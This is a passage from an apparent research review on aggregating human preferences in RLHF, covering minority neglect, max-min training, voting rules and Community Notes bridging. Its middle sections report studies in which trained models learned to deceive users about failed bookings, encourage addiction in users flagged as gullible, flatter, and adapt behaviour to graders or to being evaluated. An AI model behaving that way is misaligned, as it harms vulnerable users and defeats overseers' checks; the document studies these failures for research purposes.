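Chakraborty and colleagues also used pooled preferences to train GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. Eighty percent of the preference data came from a simulated majority that liked positive reviews and was indifferent to length. The other 20% came from a minority that liked short reviews and was indifferent to sentiment. After training, the model wrote highly positive but long reviews, which satisfied the majority but not the minority.

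The two groups' preferences did not conflict, since a review can be both positive and short. Pooling the labels should have weakened the minority's preference without erasing it. Between two equally positive reviews, all of the minority and half of the majority would choose the shorter one, so 60% of the labels would favor it. Between two reviews of equal length, 90% of the labels would favor the more positive one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these rates correspond to reward differences of about 0.41 for brevity and 2.20 for positive sentiment.

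That imbalance could lead the policy to neglect the weaker preference during training. If the two qualities vary independently and equally often among the policy's responses, sentiment accounts for about 97% of the variance in the training signal. The policy could then improve sentiment for a long time before it learned much about length. The reward model may also have failed to learn the weaker preference, or positive reviews may have tended to be longer. Comparing the pooled model's scores for short and long reviews would help to distinguish these explanations.

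The researchers' alternative, max-min training, works as follows:

1. Start with one reward model per group, without knowing who belongs to which group.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices.
3. Refit each reward model to its assigned raters, and repeat the assignment until it settles.
4. During policy training, find the group whose reward is currently lowest and update the policy to raise it.

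In the film-review experiment, this produced reviews that were both positive and concise. Chakraborty and colleagues then tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model, using three pairs of simulated groups. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the untrained model's, averaged over the pairs.

| Training | Larger group | Smaller group |
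|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward, groups of equal size | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Pooled reward, 2:1 | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Pooled reward, 6:1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Pooled reward, 10:1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| Max-min | 56.6% | 57.2% |

When the ratio between the groups was ten to one, training made the model worse by the smaller group's standards. The larger group's win rate was the same as when the groups were equal. Each test used only 50 prompts, so a single win rate could easily be off by seven points, but the smaller group's win rate fell in all three pairs.

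Max-min training did best for both groups on average. However, it appears to have used groups of equal size, so the fair comparison is with the first row, where the gains are small. The table therefore doesn't show how well the method works when a group supplies little data.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, reran the film-review setting with minorities of different sizes. Max-min training served the minority worse as its share of the data shrank, and the minority came near parity with the majority only once its share reached about 20%. This happens because a reward model fitted only to a small group has few labels to learn from, and its error is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of labels. A group with 5% of the data therefore gets about twice the error of one with 20%.

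The paper's proposed method learns a shared set of features from everyone's labels, then uses each group's labels only to learn how that group weights them. In tests on film reviews, math and dialogue, it beat max-min training by up to 20% in win rate. A group can thus lose out even under a rule designed to protect it, because the rule relies on what the reward model has learned about the group.

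### What optimization adds

In these experiments, giving the smaller group more influence in training improved its results, which is the kind of evidence needed to show learned neglect. But max-min training both keeps the groups' reward models separate and favors whichever group is worse off. Training a policy on the weighted mean of separate reward models would show how much each change contributes to the improvement. The policies received no cues about which group would judge a response, so the neglect did not come from tailoring responses to the expected judge.

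Optimization does add something to the neglect already present in the reward. A fitted reward model can preserve the size of a minority, because a 60–40 split produces a smaller score difference than a 90–10 split. Policy training tends to destroy that information. Suppose a policy initially produces two responses equally often, and a share $s$ of raters prefers the first. The fitted scores then differ by $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$. Under the exact solution for KL-penalized training given earlier, the trained policy produces the first response with probability

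$$\frac{s^{1/\beta}}{s^{1/\beta} + (1-s)^{1/\beta}}$$

| Raters who prefer the first response | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | over 99.9% |

With a penalty of $\beta = 1$, the policy's responses match the split among raters, but with $\beta = 0.1$, two raters in five see the response they prefer only 2% of the time. The ensemble experiments of Coste and colleagues included penalties of 0.1 and smaller, although a penalty's effect also depends on the scale of the reward.

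The size of the majority doesn't affect best-of-n selection. If the policy produces each of two responses half the time and the reward model scores four samples, the majority's choice is selected 94% of the time, whether 51% or 99% of raters prefer it.

Majority labels record a 60–40 split as if it were unanimous. The data then places no limit on the score difference between the two responses, so even a policy trained with $\beta = 1$ can produce the response the majority preferred almost every time.

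## Can a policy tell evaluators apart and treat them differently?

In the experiments on pooled preferences, the policy had no information about which group would judge a response. With user feedback, the person who rates a response usually wrote the prompt too, and the policy's input sometimes also includes notes from earlier conversations. If the prompt or notes predict what the person will reward, training can teach the policy to treat people differently.

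Treating evaluators differently is often useful, as when a tutor explains more to a beginner than to an expert. It becomes harmful when the policy can recognize people who reward responses that are bad for them.

### Training on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the founding study of this problem, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They call a user gameable if harmful means, such as deception, can get positive feedback from that user. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model with 8 billion parameters, in four settings. The last column shows what the model learned when every user was gameable.

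| Setting | Situation | Learned behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user describes a problem such as gambling or drug use | Encourages the harmful habit |
| Booking | A booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Claims that the booking succeeded, or talks the user out of it |
| Advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leaves out the drawbacks, so the user is more likely to go ahead |
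| Politics | A user's question reveals a political opinion | Agrees strongly, even with extreme views |

No real people took part. Language models played the users, and training repeated the following steps:

1. The policy talks with a new batch of simulated users.
2. Each simulated user rates the responses from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.
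4. An algorithm called KTO, which can learn from separate good and bad examples instead of matched pairs, makes the first kind of response more likely and the second less likely.

Before training, the model almost always behaved acceptably, except in some of the advice conversations. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned it too.

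Parts of the design made this easier. The booking tool always failed, and users who took the harmful action in the advice setting had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. They also thought it implausible that everyone who seeks therapy would reward bad advice, so they ran a second experiment in which only some users did.

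### When only 2% of users are gameable

In the second experiment, the policy received notes about each user at the start of a therapy conversation. The notes implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the other users made their own decisions. The two kinds of user also rated responses differently.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the gameable share shrank.

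Williams and colleagues also took a model trained with 10% gameable users and compared its responses to the same request from the same person, changing the notes about him. In one example, a restaurant owner who has been off methamphetamine for three days asks whether to take a little to stay awake at work. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model told him to take it. When they described him as willing to examine how his addiction affected his family, the model argued against it and suggested other ways to cope. The difference matched what each kind of user rewarded, and the original model rarely gave harmful advice in this setting. This is strong evidence of conditional targeting, at least for simulated users.

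Standard safety tests did not detect the change. Williams and colleagues used two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and one of toxic language. Scores often barely changed even when all users in training were gameable, and when only 2% were, the scores matched the original model's. The tests contained none of the cues that triggered the harmful behavior.

Reading conversations like those used in training would work better. If the policy harms every gameable user and no one else, a random sample of 100 such conversations has an 87% chance of including at least one harmful case. But usually only the developer can draw such a sample, and someone still has to recognize the harm. Williams and colleagues found that language-model judges often missed the subtler manipulation in the booking and advice settings.

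They also tried two remedies during training. Adding safety data helped little, and filtering out conversations that another model classified as harmful helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

### Why a small minority is enough

A group of 2% would rarely decide a majority vote, but with one user per response the ratings simply add up, so no user's rating is more pivotal than another's. Suppose users give these average ratings:

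| Response | Gameable users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | 9 | 2 |
| Cautious | 4 | 8 |

If the policy can't tell users apart and 2% are gameable, encouragement earns an average of 2.14 and caution earns 7.92, so the policy should be cautious with everyone. If it can identify the gameable users, it can encourage them and be cautious with the rest, for an average of 8.02. The gain is only 0.10 points, but the other users' ratings don't reduce it, because those users never see the encouraging responses.

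More generally, let $q$ be the probability that a user is gameable, given the cues in the conversation. Let $G$ be the rating a harmful response gains with a gameable user and $L$ the rating it loses with anyone else. The harmful response earns more on average when

$$q > \frac{L}{G + L}$$

In the example, $G$ is 5 and $L$ is 6, so the threshold is about 55%. The share of gameable users in the population affects the decision only through $q$, which a clear cue can raise from 2% to nearly 100%.

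The policy can therefore exploit these users because it can recognize them, their ratings respond strongly to harmful advice, and treating them badly does not lower its ratings from other users. The last condition may hold only approximately in a real model, since an update that changes its behavior toward one user can also change how it treats similar users.

The training algorithm affects how quickly a policy learns from a rare group. Under GRPO, the signal on a gameable user's prompt depends only on that user's ratings, and dividing by the standard deviation makes it about as strong as the signal on anyone else's prompt. The KTO procedure can give a small group even more weight. If 2% of users are gameable, a batch of 160 conversations would include about three of theirs. If the procedure picks the ten best-rated conversations from the whole batch and those three are among them, 2% of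 the users supply 30% of the positive examples.

In an earlier simulation, small gains were enough to produce manipulation. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) trained an algorithm to show each simulated user 30 political posts from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources, and rewarded it for each click. They assumed that seeing posts from the opposing side would make left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click on posts from their own side later.

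The algorithm learned a strategy with three phases. With a left-wing user, it first showed left-wing and centrist posts to find out the user's views. It then showed mostly right-wing posts, which got few clicks but polarized the user, and in the second half it showed mostly left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist, whose preferences it could not shift, it mostly showed what the user already liked. A simple comparison policy earned similar rewards by trying sources at random for ten posts and then staying with the most successful one. Retraining still produced the manipulative strategy every time.

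Feedback from a few users can also change what a model tells everyone, which is the opposite of targeting. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model spread false information. A small share of the feedback therefore doesn't guarantee a small effect, especially on topics that few other users rate.

### How little information the policy needs

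Describing a user as gullible is an unusually direct cue, so Williams and colleagues tested weaker ones in experiments where half the users were gameable.

| Cue | Result |
|---|---|
| Fairly clear hints in the user's message, with no notes | The policy learned to target faster than with notes |
| Faint hints in the message | It struggled with one exchange but succeeded with two |
| Identical opening messages | It learned to target from the user's later replies, with many mistakes |
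| Favorite color in the notes, red for gameable users and blue for others | It learned to target faster than with notes about gullibility |

The favorite-color result shows that a cue doesn't have to describe a weakness. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may even slow learning by making a safety-trained model more careful. Developers can't prevent targeting just by removing signs of vulnerability from the notes, because any detail that correlates with a user's ratings could also serve as a cue.

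With identical opening messages, the policy behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. The groups were equal in size, so 79% of the harmful conversations involved a gameable user, well above the 55% threshold in the example. If only 2% of users were gameable and the policy behaved harmfully at the same rates, that share would fall to 7%, and harmful behavior would lower the policy's average reward. Williams and colleagues also expect these rates to depend on the share of gameable users. So targeting a very small group probably requires a much clearer cue than targeting half the population.

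### Larger models can be safer or more exploitative

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, studied which models learn this behavior. They used GRPO to train 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in versions of the therapy, advice and politics settings where half the users were gameable. They sampled five responses to each of 600 prompts and repeated every run with three random seeds.

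A separate language model rated how harmful each response was. The exploitation gap is the average rating for responses to gameable users minus the average for responses to other users. The researchers recorded the gap's highest value during training and calculated the rank correlation between that value and model size, which is 1 if larger models always have larger gaps and −1 if they always have smaller ones.

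| Setting | How the policy could recognize gameable users | Correlation between size and exploitation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Notes described their character | −0.84 |
| Advice | They sounded as if they wanted approval | +0.81 |
| Politics | They sounded set in their views | +0.72 |

Larger models exploited gameable users less in therapy and more in the other two settings. The politics result is the least reliable, because leaving out one model could reduce the correlation to 0.12.

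To explain the reversal, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step to resemble therapy. First they told the model it was a therapy chatbot, which removed the positive correlation with size. They then added notes describing gameable users as vulnerable, which moved the correlation slightly further toward the therapy result, though with high variance. Finally, they gave both groups messages in the same style, and the correlation came close to the one in therapy.

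The researchers conclude that larger models respond better to explicit reasons for caution, such as a therapist's role or a stated vulnerability, but are also better at picking up a user's wish for approval. Because each change built on the previous ones, the experiment doesn't show the effect of removing the style difference alone.

Models also had more ways to please gameable users safely in the therapy setting. For example, responses that asked the user questions tended to earn higher ratings in both therapy and advice. The larger models' best-rated therapy responses were much less harmful than the smaller models'. Harmfulness explained only 5% of the variation in gameable users' ratings in therapy, compared with 29% in advice and 65% in politics. These percentages partly reflect which responses the models happened to produce, so they don't prove that the simulated therapy users cared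 less about encouragement.

### The policy has to produce the harmful response first

As with weaknesses in judges, training can teach a policy to exploit these users only if the policy already produces some harmful responses. Each model generated about 1,500 responses to gameable users, so if only one in 10,000 were harmful, there would probably be none for training to reinforce.

Larger chat models exploit gameable users less often because of their safety training, not their size alone. Eshuijs and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training. Both exploited gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models of the same size showed little or no exploitation.

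A model's initial responses didn't indicate how well protected it was. Three Qwen models, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, all began therapy training with a gap of zero. The 4-billion-parameter model's gap then rose sharply in the second half of training and ended above those of the two smaller Qwen models. The researchers sampled only 100 responses from each initial model in each setting, and a sample of that size has about a 90% chance of missing a behavior that occurs in one of every 1,000 responses. But the probability the initial model assigned to harmful responses, relative to safe ones, didn't predict the outcome across settings either.

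Most existing safety benchmarks were also poor predictors of exploitation. The exception was a sycophancy test in the advice setting, where models with safer scores exploited users less (a correlation of −0.87). Scores on the same test did not correlate significantly with exploitation in the therapy setting.

These results are compatible with the 2024 study's finding that harmful behavior emerges readily. That study's KTO procedure searched a whole batch for the best-rated conversations, so a response that was rare for any single user could still enter training, whereas GRPO compares a few responses to one prompt. Eshuijs and colleagues also did not test a setting where only a small minority of users were gameable, so the evidence for the 2% result still comes from the original study.

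Both studies used only simulated user feedback, which is a rough substitute for feedback from real users. When Eshuijs and colleagues had a second language model predict the same users' ratings, the two models' predictions were within one point of each other on a ten-point scale for only 12% of responses. Their measure of harm was more reliable, agreeing with three human raters almost as well as those raters agreed with one another. The studies show that training can produce this kind of targeting, but not how often real users give both the clear cues and the harmful ratings it requires. OpenAI's GPT-4o update did use real thumbs-up ratings, but the company's account described flattery in general, not different treatment of particular users.

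### Paid raters are usually hidden from the policy

Williams and colleagues raise the main objection to extending their result to ordinary RLHF, which is that a policy generally has no information about the paid rater who will judge its response. The policy can still exploit weaknesses that most raters share, but it can't adapt to one rater's habits. They note an exception for raters who chat with the model themselves, as in Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, because what these raters write can reveal something about them.

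A rater's writing can help identify them. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined three datasets of questions or sentences that crowdworkers had written to train language models. A few workers had written most of the examples. The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, to recognize the five most productive workers in each dataset from their text alone.

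They measured success with the F1 score, which combines how many of a worker's examples the model finds with how often its guesses are right. A perfect score is 1. In a dataset of common-sense questions, the model's scores for the five workers ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. Its scores were below 0.5 on a dataset of about 400,000 examples by 380 workers.

Knowing who wrote a question also helped the model answer it. When Geva and colleagues added each worker's ID to the input, accuracy on a set of science questions rose from 52.2% to 56.4%. The model also relied on writers' habits without the ID, since its accuracy on these questions fell by up to 23 percentage points when the test examples came from workers it had not seen in training. The workers wrote examples but did not rate responses, so the study shows that a model can recognize people from their text, not that a policy learns to please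 them. Recognizing raters and pleasing them are closely related when a rater writes the prompt and then judges the answer.

### How a rater's identity can leak through the prompt

If the developer assigns raters by topic or language, a rater can be predictable even without writing anything. In ordinary RLHF, this affects the policy through the reward model. The prompt must indicate who is likely to have judged such responses, and the reward model must learn to associate that kind of prompt with particular preferences.

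Suppose one group of raters supplies 20% of all labels and prefers formal responses 90% of the time, while everyone else prefers them 10% of the time. Over the whole dataset, formal responses win 26% of comparisons. Now suppose the group speaks Portuguese and supplies 80% of the labels on Portuguese prompts. Formal responses then win 74% of comparisons in that language. A reward model that takes language into account will favor formal responses in Portuguese and informal ones elsewhere, even though its inputs don't identify the raters.

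Leakage helps the minority here, because they would lose if the reward model ignored language. But users who write in Portuguese and share the majority's taste now get answers that suit the minority raters instead. The policy may also have learned something true about Portuguese readers, but the labels alone can't show whether it has. Likewise, if one lawyer judges every legal prompt, the data can't separate that lawyer's taste from the requirements of legal writing.

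When the same rater judges several turns of a conversation, their earlier replies also show the policy what they liked or disliked. Assigning raters to prompts at random removes the link between topic and rater, but it doesn't help if the raters write the prompts themselves.

Automatic graders are often the easiest to identify. Coding tasks usually come with tests that determine the reward, so a model that recognizes a coding task can often guess how its grader works.

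### Models that reason about their graders

Recent models reason about their graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied reasoning about feedback and oversight that goes beyond the task. According to OpenAI, which published the work, such reasoning increased in o3 and newer models during some of the reinforcement learning meant to improve their capabilities. The increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games.

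Written reasoning can be a poor guide to what caused an action, however. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what a model believed about its grader and measured how its behavior changed. Their method has three steps:

1. Generate thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader rewards one behavior and another authority, such as the company's leadership, prefers the opposite. Then generate a second set with the preferences reversed.
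2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

Without the other authority, a model might infer that users or developers want whatever the grader rewards. The researchers avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, since a capable model may recognize that as a test.

They applied the method to two versions of o3 from different points in training, both before any safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could complete the task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

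| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards task completion | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the documents roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by about 68 in the late one. On 14 sets of coding tasks, the model also generally became more likely during training to follow the grader's preferred coding style over that of users or developers. But the documents had a side effect in the early version, where both sets of documents made broken promises less common than before fine-tuning, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty.

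To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three other models, each to please the grader, users or the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each model followed.

Højmark and colleagues also review evidence that models can take graders into account without mentioning them. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward, which suggests that the representation helped it earn reward.

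This evidence weakens the assumption that a policy can't target a hidden grader. A model can use the task and what it has learned about its own training to infer what a grader probably rewards. But these experiments changed the model's beliefs about what one grader rewards, not about which of several graders would judge it. Testing whether a policy distinguishes members of a hidden panel would require graders with different standards and a cue that predicts which one will judge the response.

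Models can also behave differently when they detect a test. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that reducing models' awareness of being evaluated increased covert harmful behavior, while adding awareness reduced it. An outside judge may therefore be an unreliable check even when its scores aren't part of the reward, because a model that recognizes the judge's test prompts may respond better to them than to ordinary users.

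## Can judgments be combined so that no evaluator is neglected?

Researchers have proposed several ways to protect evaluators whose judgments carry little influence. Most change how judgments are combined, which also changes who is decisive, and each has a drawback.

### Optimizing for the worst-off group

Max-min training protects small groups but needs a separate reward model for each one. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, do without reward models. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the raters' comparisons themselves, making preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. Their method shares the initials GRPO with the unrelated algorithm described earlier. It minimizes the loss $L_g$ of whichever group $g$ the policy fits worst:

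$$\min_\pi \max_g L_g(\pi)$$

A group's weight grows with the losses it accumulates during training, so the group with the highest loss becomes decisive, whatever its size.

Ramesh and colleagues tested this method on opinion surveys from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a model with 2 billion parameters. They treated each country's most popular answer as the preferred response. Compared with ordinary training, the method improved accuracy for the worst-off group and narrowed the gap between groups. It gave more weight to two groups for which the model was poor at ranking responses before preference training. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan, which had more data than India or China, so correcting only for group size would not have helped them.

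The prompts named the group, however, so the policy could give each country its own answer and never had to compromise.

A high loss can also mean that a group is divided. If its members split 60–40 on every comparison, its average loss can't fall below 0.67, however good the policy is. A second group that splits 90–10 could reach 0.33, but reducing its loss below 0.67 doesn't improve the worst-case objective. A policy can reach 0.67 for the second group by assigning a 51% chance of winning to the response that 90% of its members prefer. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on the worst case may lower average performance.

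### Choosing a voting rule through the loss

Ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting ranks responses by Borda count. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, design loss functions meant to reproduce other rules. One is Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise votes. For a score gap $\Delta$ between two responses, with $y = 1$ if the rater prefers the first and $y = -1$ otherwise, the loss is

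$$L = \frac{1}{1 + e^{y\Delta/\tau}}$$

With a small $\tau$, this is close to 1 if the scores contradict the rater and close to 0 if they agree.

In the earlier example, three raters ranked A over B over C and two ranked B over C over A. Borda put B first. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise votes. The ranking A, B, C contradicts four of the 15 votes, while B, A, C contradicts five, so Kemeny's rule puts A first. The majority decides, and the other two raters get the response they like least.

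The slopes of the Bradley–Terry and Kemeny losses show how dissenters lose influence. Suppose the model scores one response three points above another. Under Bradley–Terry, the slope with respect to this gap has magnitude 0.95 for a label that contradicts the ranking and 0.05 for a label that agrees. Under the Kemeny loss with $\tau = 1$, the magnitude is about 0.05 for both, so dissenting labels no longer have a larger effect per label to make up for their smaller number.

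An and colleagues also propose a loss for Copeland's rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each response wins. But in its sharpest form, ignoring a small penalty on large gaps, this loss adds −1 for each vote that matches the scores' ranking and +1 for each that doesn't, so minimizing it gives Kemeny's rule again. The two rules choose the same winner if one response beats every other, so the difference matters only when none does.

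In simulations with five to nine options, Bradley–Terry fitting often failed to select an option that would have won every head-to-head vote, while the Kemeny loss always selected it. The simulations fitted one free score per option and did not train a language model, so the proposal is still theoretical for RLHF.

### Juries and random draws

Gordon and colleagues proposed jury learning in 2022. A model predicts how individual raters would judge an item, and the developer chooses the makeup of the jury whose predicted judgments count. A group that supplied few labels can therefore get a larger share of the seats than its share of the data.

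Giving a group seats on a jury doesn't guarantee it influence if the jury decides by majority vote. Suppose a developer gives a small group three of 11 seats. Its jurors approve a certain kind of response with probability 0.2, and the other eight approve with probability 0.9. Each of the three has only about a 2% chance of casting the deciding vote. If the developer averages the predicted scores instead, the group has 27% of the weight. In either case, the policy trains against predictions of people's judgments, and these predictions are least reliable for groups with little data.

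Another option is to draw one rater at random to judge each response. Every rater then has the same chance of being decisive, however the others judge. In the panel of 101 raters who each approve with probability 0.7, that chance is 1 in 101, compared with about 1 in 77,000 under majority rule. But a policy that can't tell who will judge has the same expected reward as if the scores were averaged, so the draw protects a minority no better than averaging does. The draw also adds noise, since a response that one rater scores 0.9 and another 0.1 could receive either score.

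The result changes if one rater scores all the responses to a prompt. Group relative policy optimization then gives every rater's judgments an equally strong signal, much as GDPO does, and has the same risk of amplifying noise.

A lottery could also let the rater it selects choose the response. Nobody could then gain by misreporting, because a rater's report matters only when that rater alone decides. However, the lottery ignores compromises. Suppose ten raters each have a favorite response that is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and all ten value a shared second choice at 0.9. The lottery gives each rater 0.1 on average, while the second choice would give everyone 0.9. Both the case for random choice and these objections to it are theoretical.

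### Bridging between camps

Bridging-based ranking rewards approval from people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, where volunteers write notes on misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. An early version required 84% of ratings to be favorable, which a large enough camp could achieve alone. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the system's original name, replaced this with a model that predicts user $u$'s rating of note $n$:

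$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall tendency to rate notes as helpful, and $i_u$ is the rater's leniency. The factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on an axis of viewpoints, which the algorithm infers from the ratings alone. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's score, which measures support beyond what viewpoint and leniency explain. X shows notes that score at least 0.4 (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, *Auditing the Auditors*, 2026).

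Suppose eight raters are at +1 on the axis and two are at −1, all are equally lenient, and $\mu$ is 0.4. The table gives the scores that fit best without the real algorithm's penalties on large terms.

| Note | Approvals in larger camp | Approvals in smaller camp | Overall approval | Score $i_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | 0.10 |
| Bridging | 6 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 80% | 0.475 |

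Only the second note appears, although both have the same approval rate. In Wojcik and colleagues' surveys, people with different political views found that the notes this algorithm selected were helpful, and people who saw them were less likely to share the posts. Meta has adopted a similar condition. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, a note appears only if people who have disagreed about past notes agree that it is helpful.

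### Are raters at the boundary decisive?

A note's score depends on its predicted rating from someone at zero on the axis, midway between the camps. But the algorithm estimates this from everyone's ratings, so raters at the midpoint don't automatically have the most weight.

Suppose seven raters are at +1, one is at zero and two are at −1. With these positions fixed, the formula for a regression line gives each rater's weight in the note's score. For a note that favors the larger camp, assume that raters at +1, zero and −1 approve with probabilities of 95%, 50% and 5%, respectively. As before, a rater's influence is weight multiplied by responsiveness, $p(1-p)$.

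| Rater | Weight | Responsiveness | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of seven in the larger camp | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| One at the midpoint | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.035 |
| Each of two in the smaller camp | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The boundary rater has by far the most influence here because the others are almost certain to approve or reject the note. If the note is neutral enough that everyone approves with probability 0.5, all raters are equally responsive, and each member of the smaller camp has the most influence. Bridging therefore makes boundary raters decisive for slanted notes and the smaller camp decisive for neutral ones. If the camps are the same size and equally far from zero, all raters have the same weight, and their influence differs only when their responsiveness does.

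The rule protects only groups that the axis separates. If a few raters in both camps want notes in simpler language, the model treats their dissent as noise. Accurate notes that one camp dislikes also stay hidden.

### AI writers trained on rater feedback

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting language models write notes while only humans rate them, and using the ratings to improve the models. X opened its system to AI writers in September 2025. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), Miller, Baxter and colleagues describe the largest AI writer, which their company, SpaceXAI, runs. It uses a version of Grok trained on what people previously found helpful. Other models choose promising posts and reject drafts unlikely to succeed.

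In four weeks of June 2026, this writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters approved for display, while its notes received 22% of all ratings. Of the ratings its notes received, 29% went to notes that X ended up showing, compared with 17% for the most successful human writers. A policy can thus learn to win approval across camps, at least with help from these filters. But Miller and colleagues report outcomes by writer and topic, not by raters' viewpoint, so we can't tell from these figures whether one camp is less satisfied than the other.

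The writer can also improve its success rate by avoiding difficult posts. X rewards this by allowing 50 notes a day from a writer with a success rate of 10%, after subtracting notes rated unhelpful, and 500 from one with 20%. In the largest feed of candidate posts, the filter for promising posts reduced coverage of posts with successful human-written notes from 73.4% to 55.8%. An evaluator who wants notes on divisive posts may therefore not get them, even if every note they rate is good.

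Another model checks incoming ratings every minute, sorted into three groups by the raters' viewpoint, and deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed. It can delete a note after only three ratings if it is confident enough, although a note usually needs about ten to appear. The first few raters can therefore get a note deleted before anyone else sees it.

### Raters who adapt to the rule

All these methods assume raters report what they think. In September 2022, Community Notes began scoring raters on whether they agreed with a note's final status, and new members needed a high enough score before they could write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings before and after the change. The share of raters aligned with the minority fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the center, with their average distance from it falling from 0.52 to 0.41.

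Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between ratings and how closely the rater's viewpoint matched the note's fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The researchers attribute these shifts to strategic conformity, but Twitter also changed owners that October, and some raters may really have become less partisan. Raters who had been through the rule change shifted more than new ones, which supports the researchers' explanation but doesn't rule out the others.

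If raters do conform, bridging can count their caution as agreement between camps. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose judgments are consistent after the model accounts for their viewpoint and leniency. A rater who reliably disagrees with the majority then keeps their influence. On past Community Notes data, this weighting predicted new ratings better than the existing algorithm.

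Raters may also exaggerate to gain influence. Suppose five raters want the reward to give detail a weight of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and the developer uses the mean, 0.5. The last rater can move the mean to 0.8 by reporting 2.3. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one such rater can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad under an existing method that maximizes average benefit. They also prove that max-min training can be manipulated.

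A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average benefit in the worst case. The lottery among ten raters comes close to this limit, with an average benefit of 0.1 when the best possible is 0.9.

Their own method leaves a small incentive to misreport. It fits a reward to each rater separately and takes the median weight for each feature, using cautious estimates. In the example, the exaggerated report leaves the median at 0.5. The incentive shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons, and with enough raters and data the policy approaches the best one. However, only the middle rater is decisive on each feature, and a rater who cares intensely has no more influence than one who barely cares. The results are proved but not tested in experiments,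 and they assume linear rewards and a policy that can vary each feature independently.

Dai and Fleisig consider strategic behavior a less pressing concern in RLHF because there are many possible responses and the result is a scoring rule rather than a single winner. This makes deliberate exaggeration hard to plan. Conforming to other raters' judgments takes much less planning, and paid raters whose work depends on agreeing with colleagues would have a reason to do it.

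### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions for every set of rankings:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a third.
- The group's ranking is consistent, so if A is above B and B above C, then A is above C.
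- No single person's preferences always prevail.

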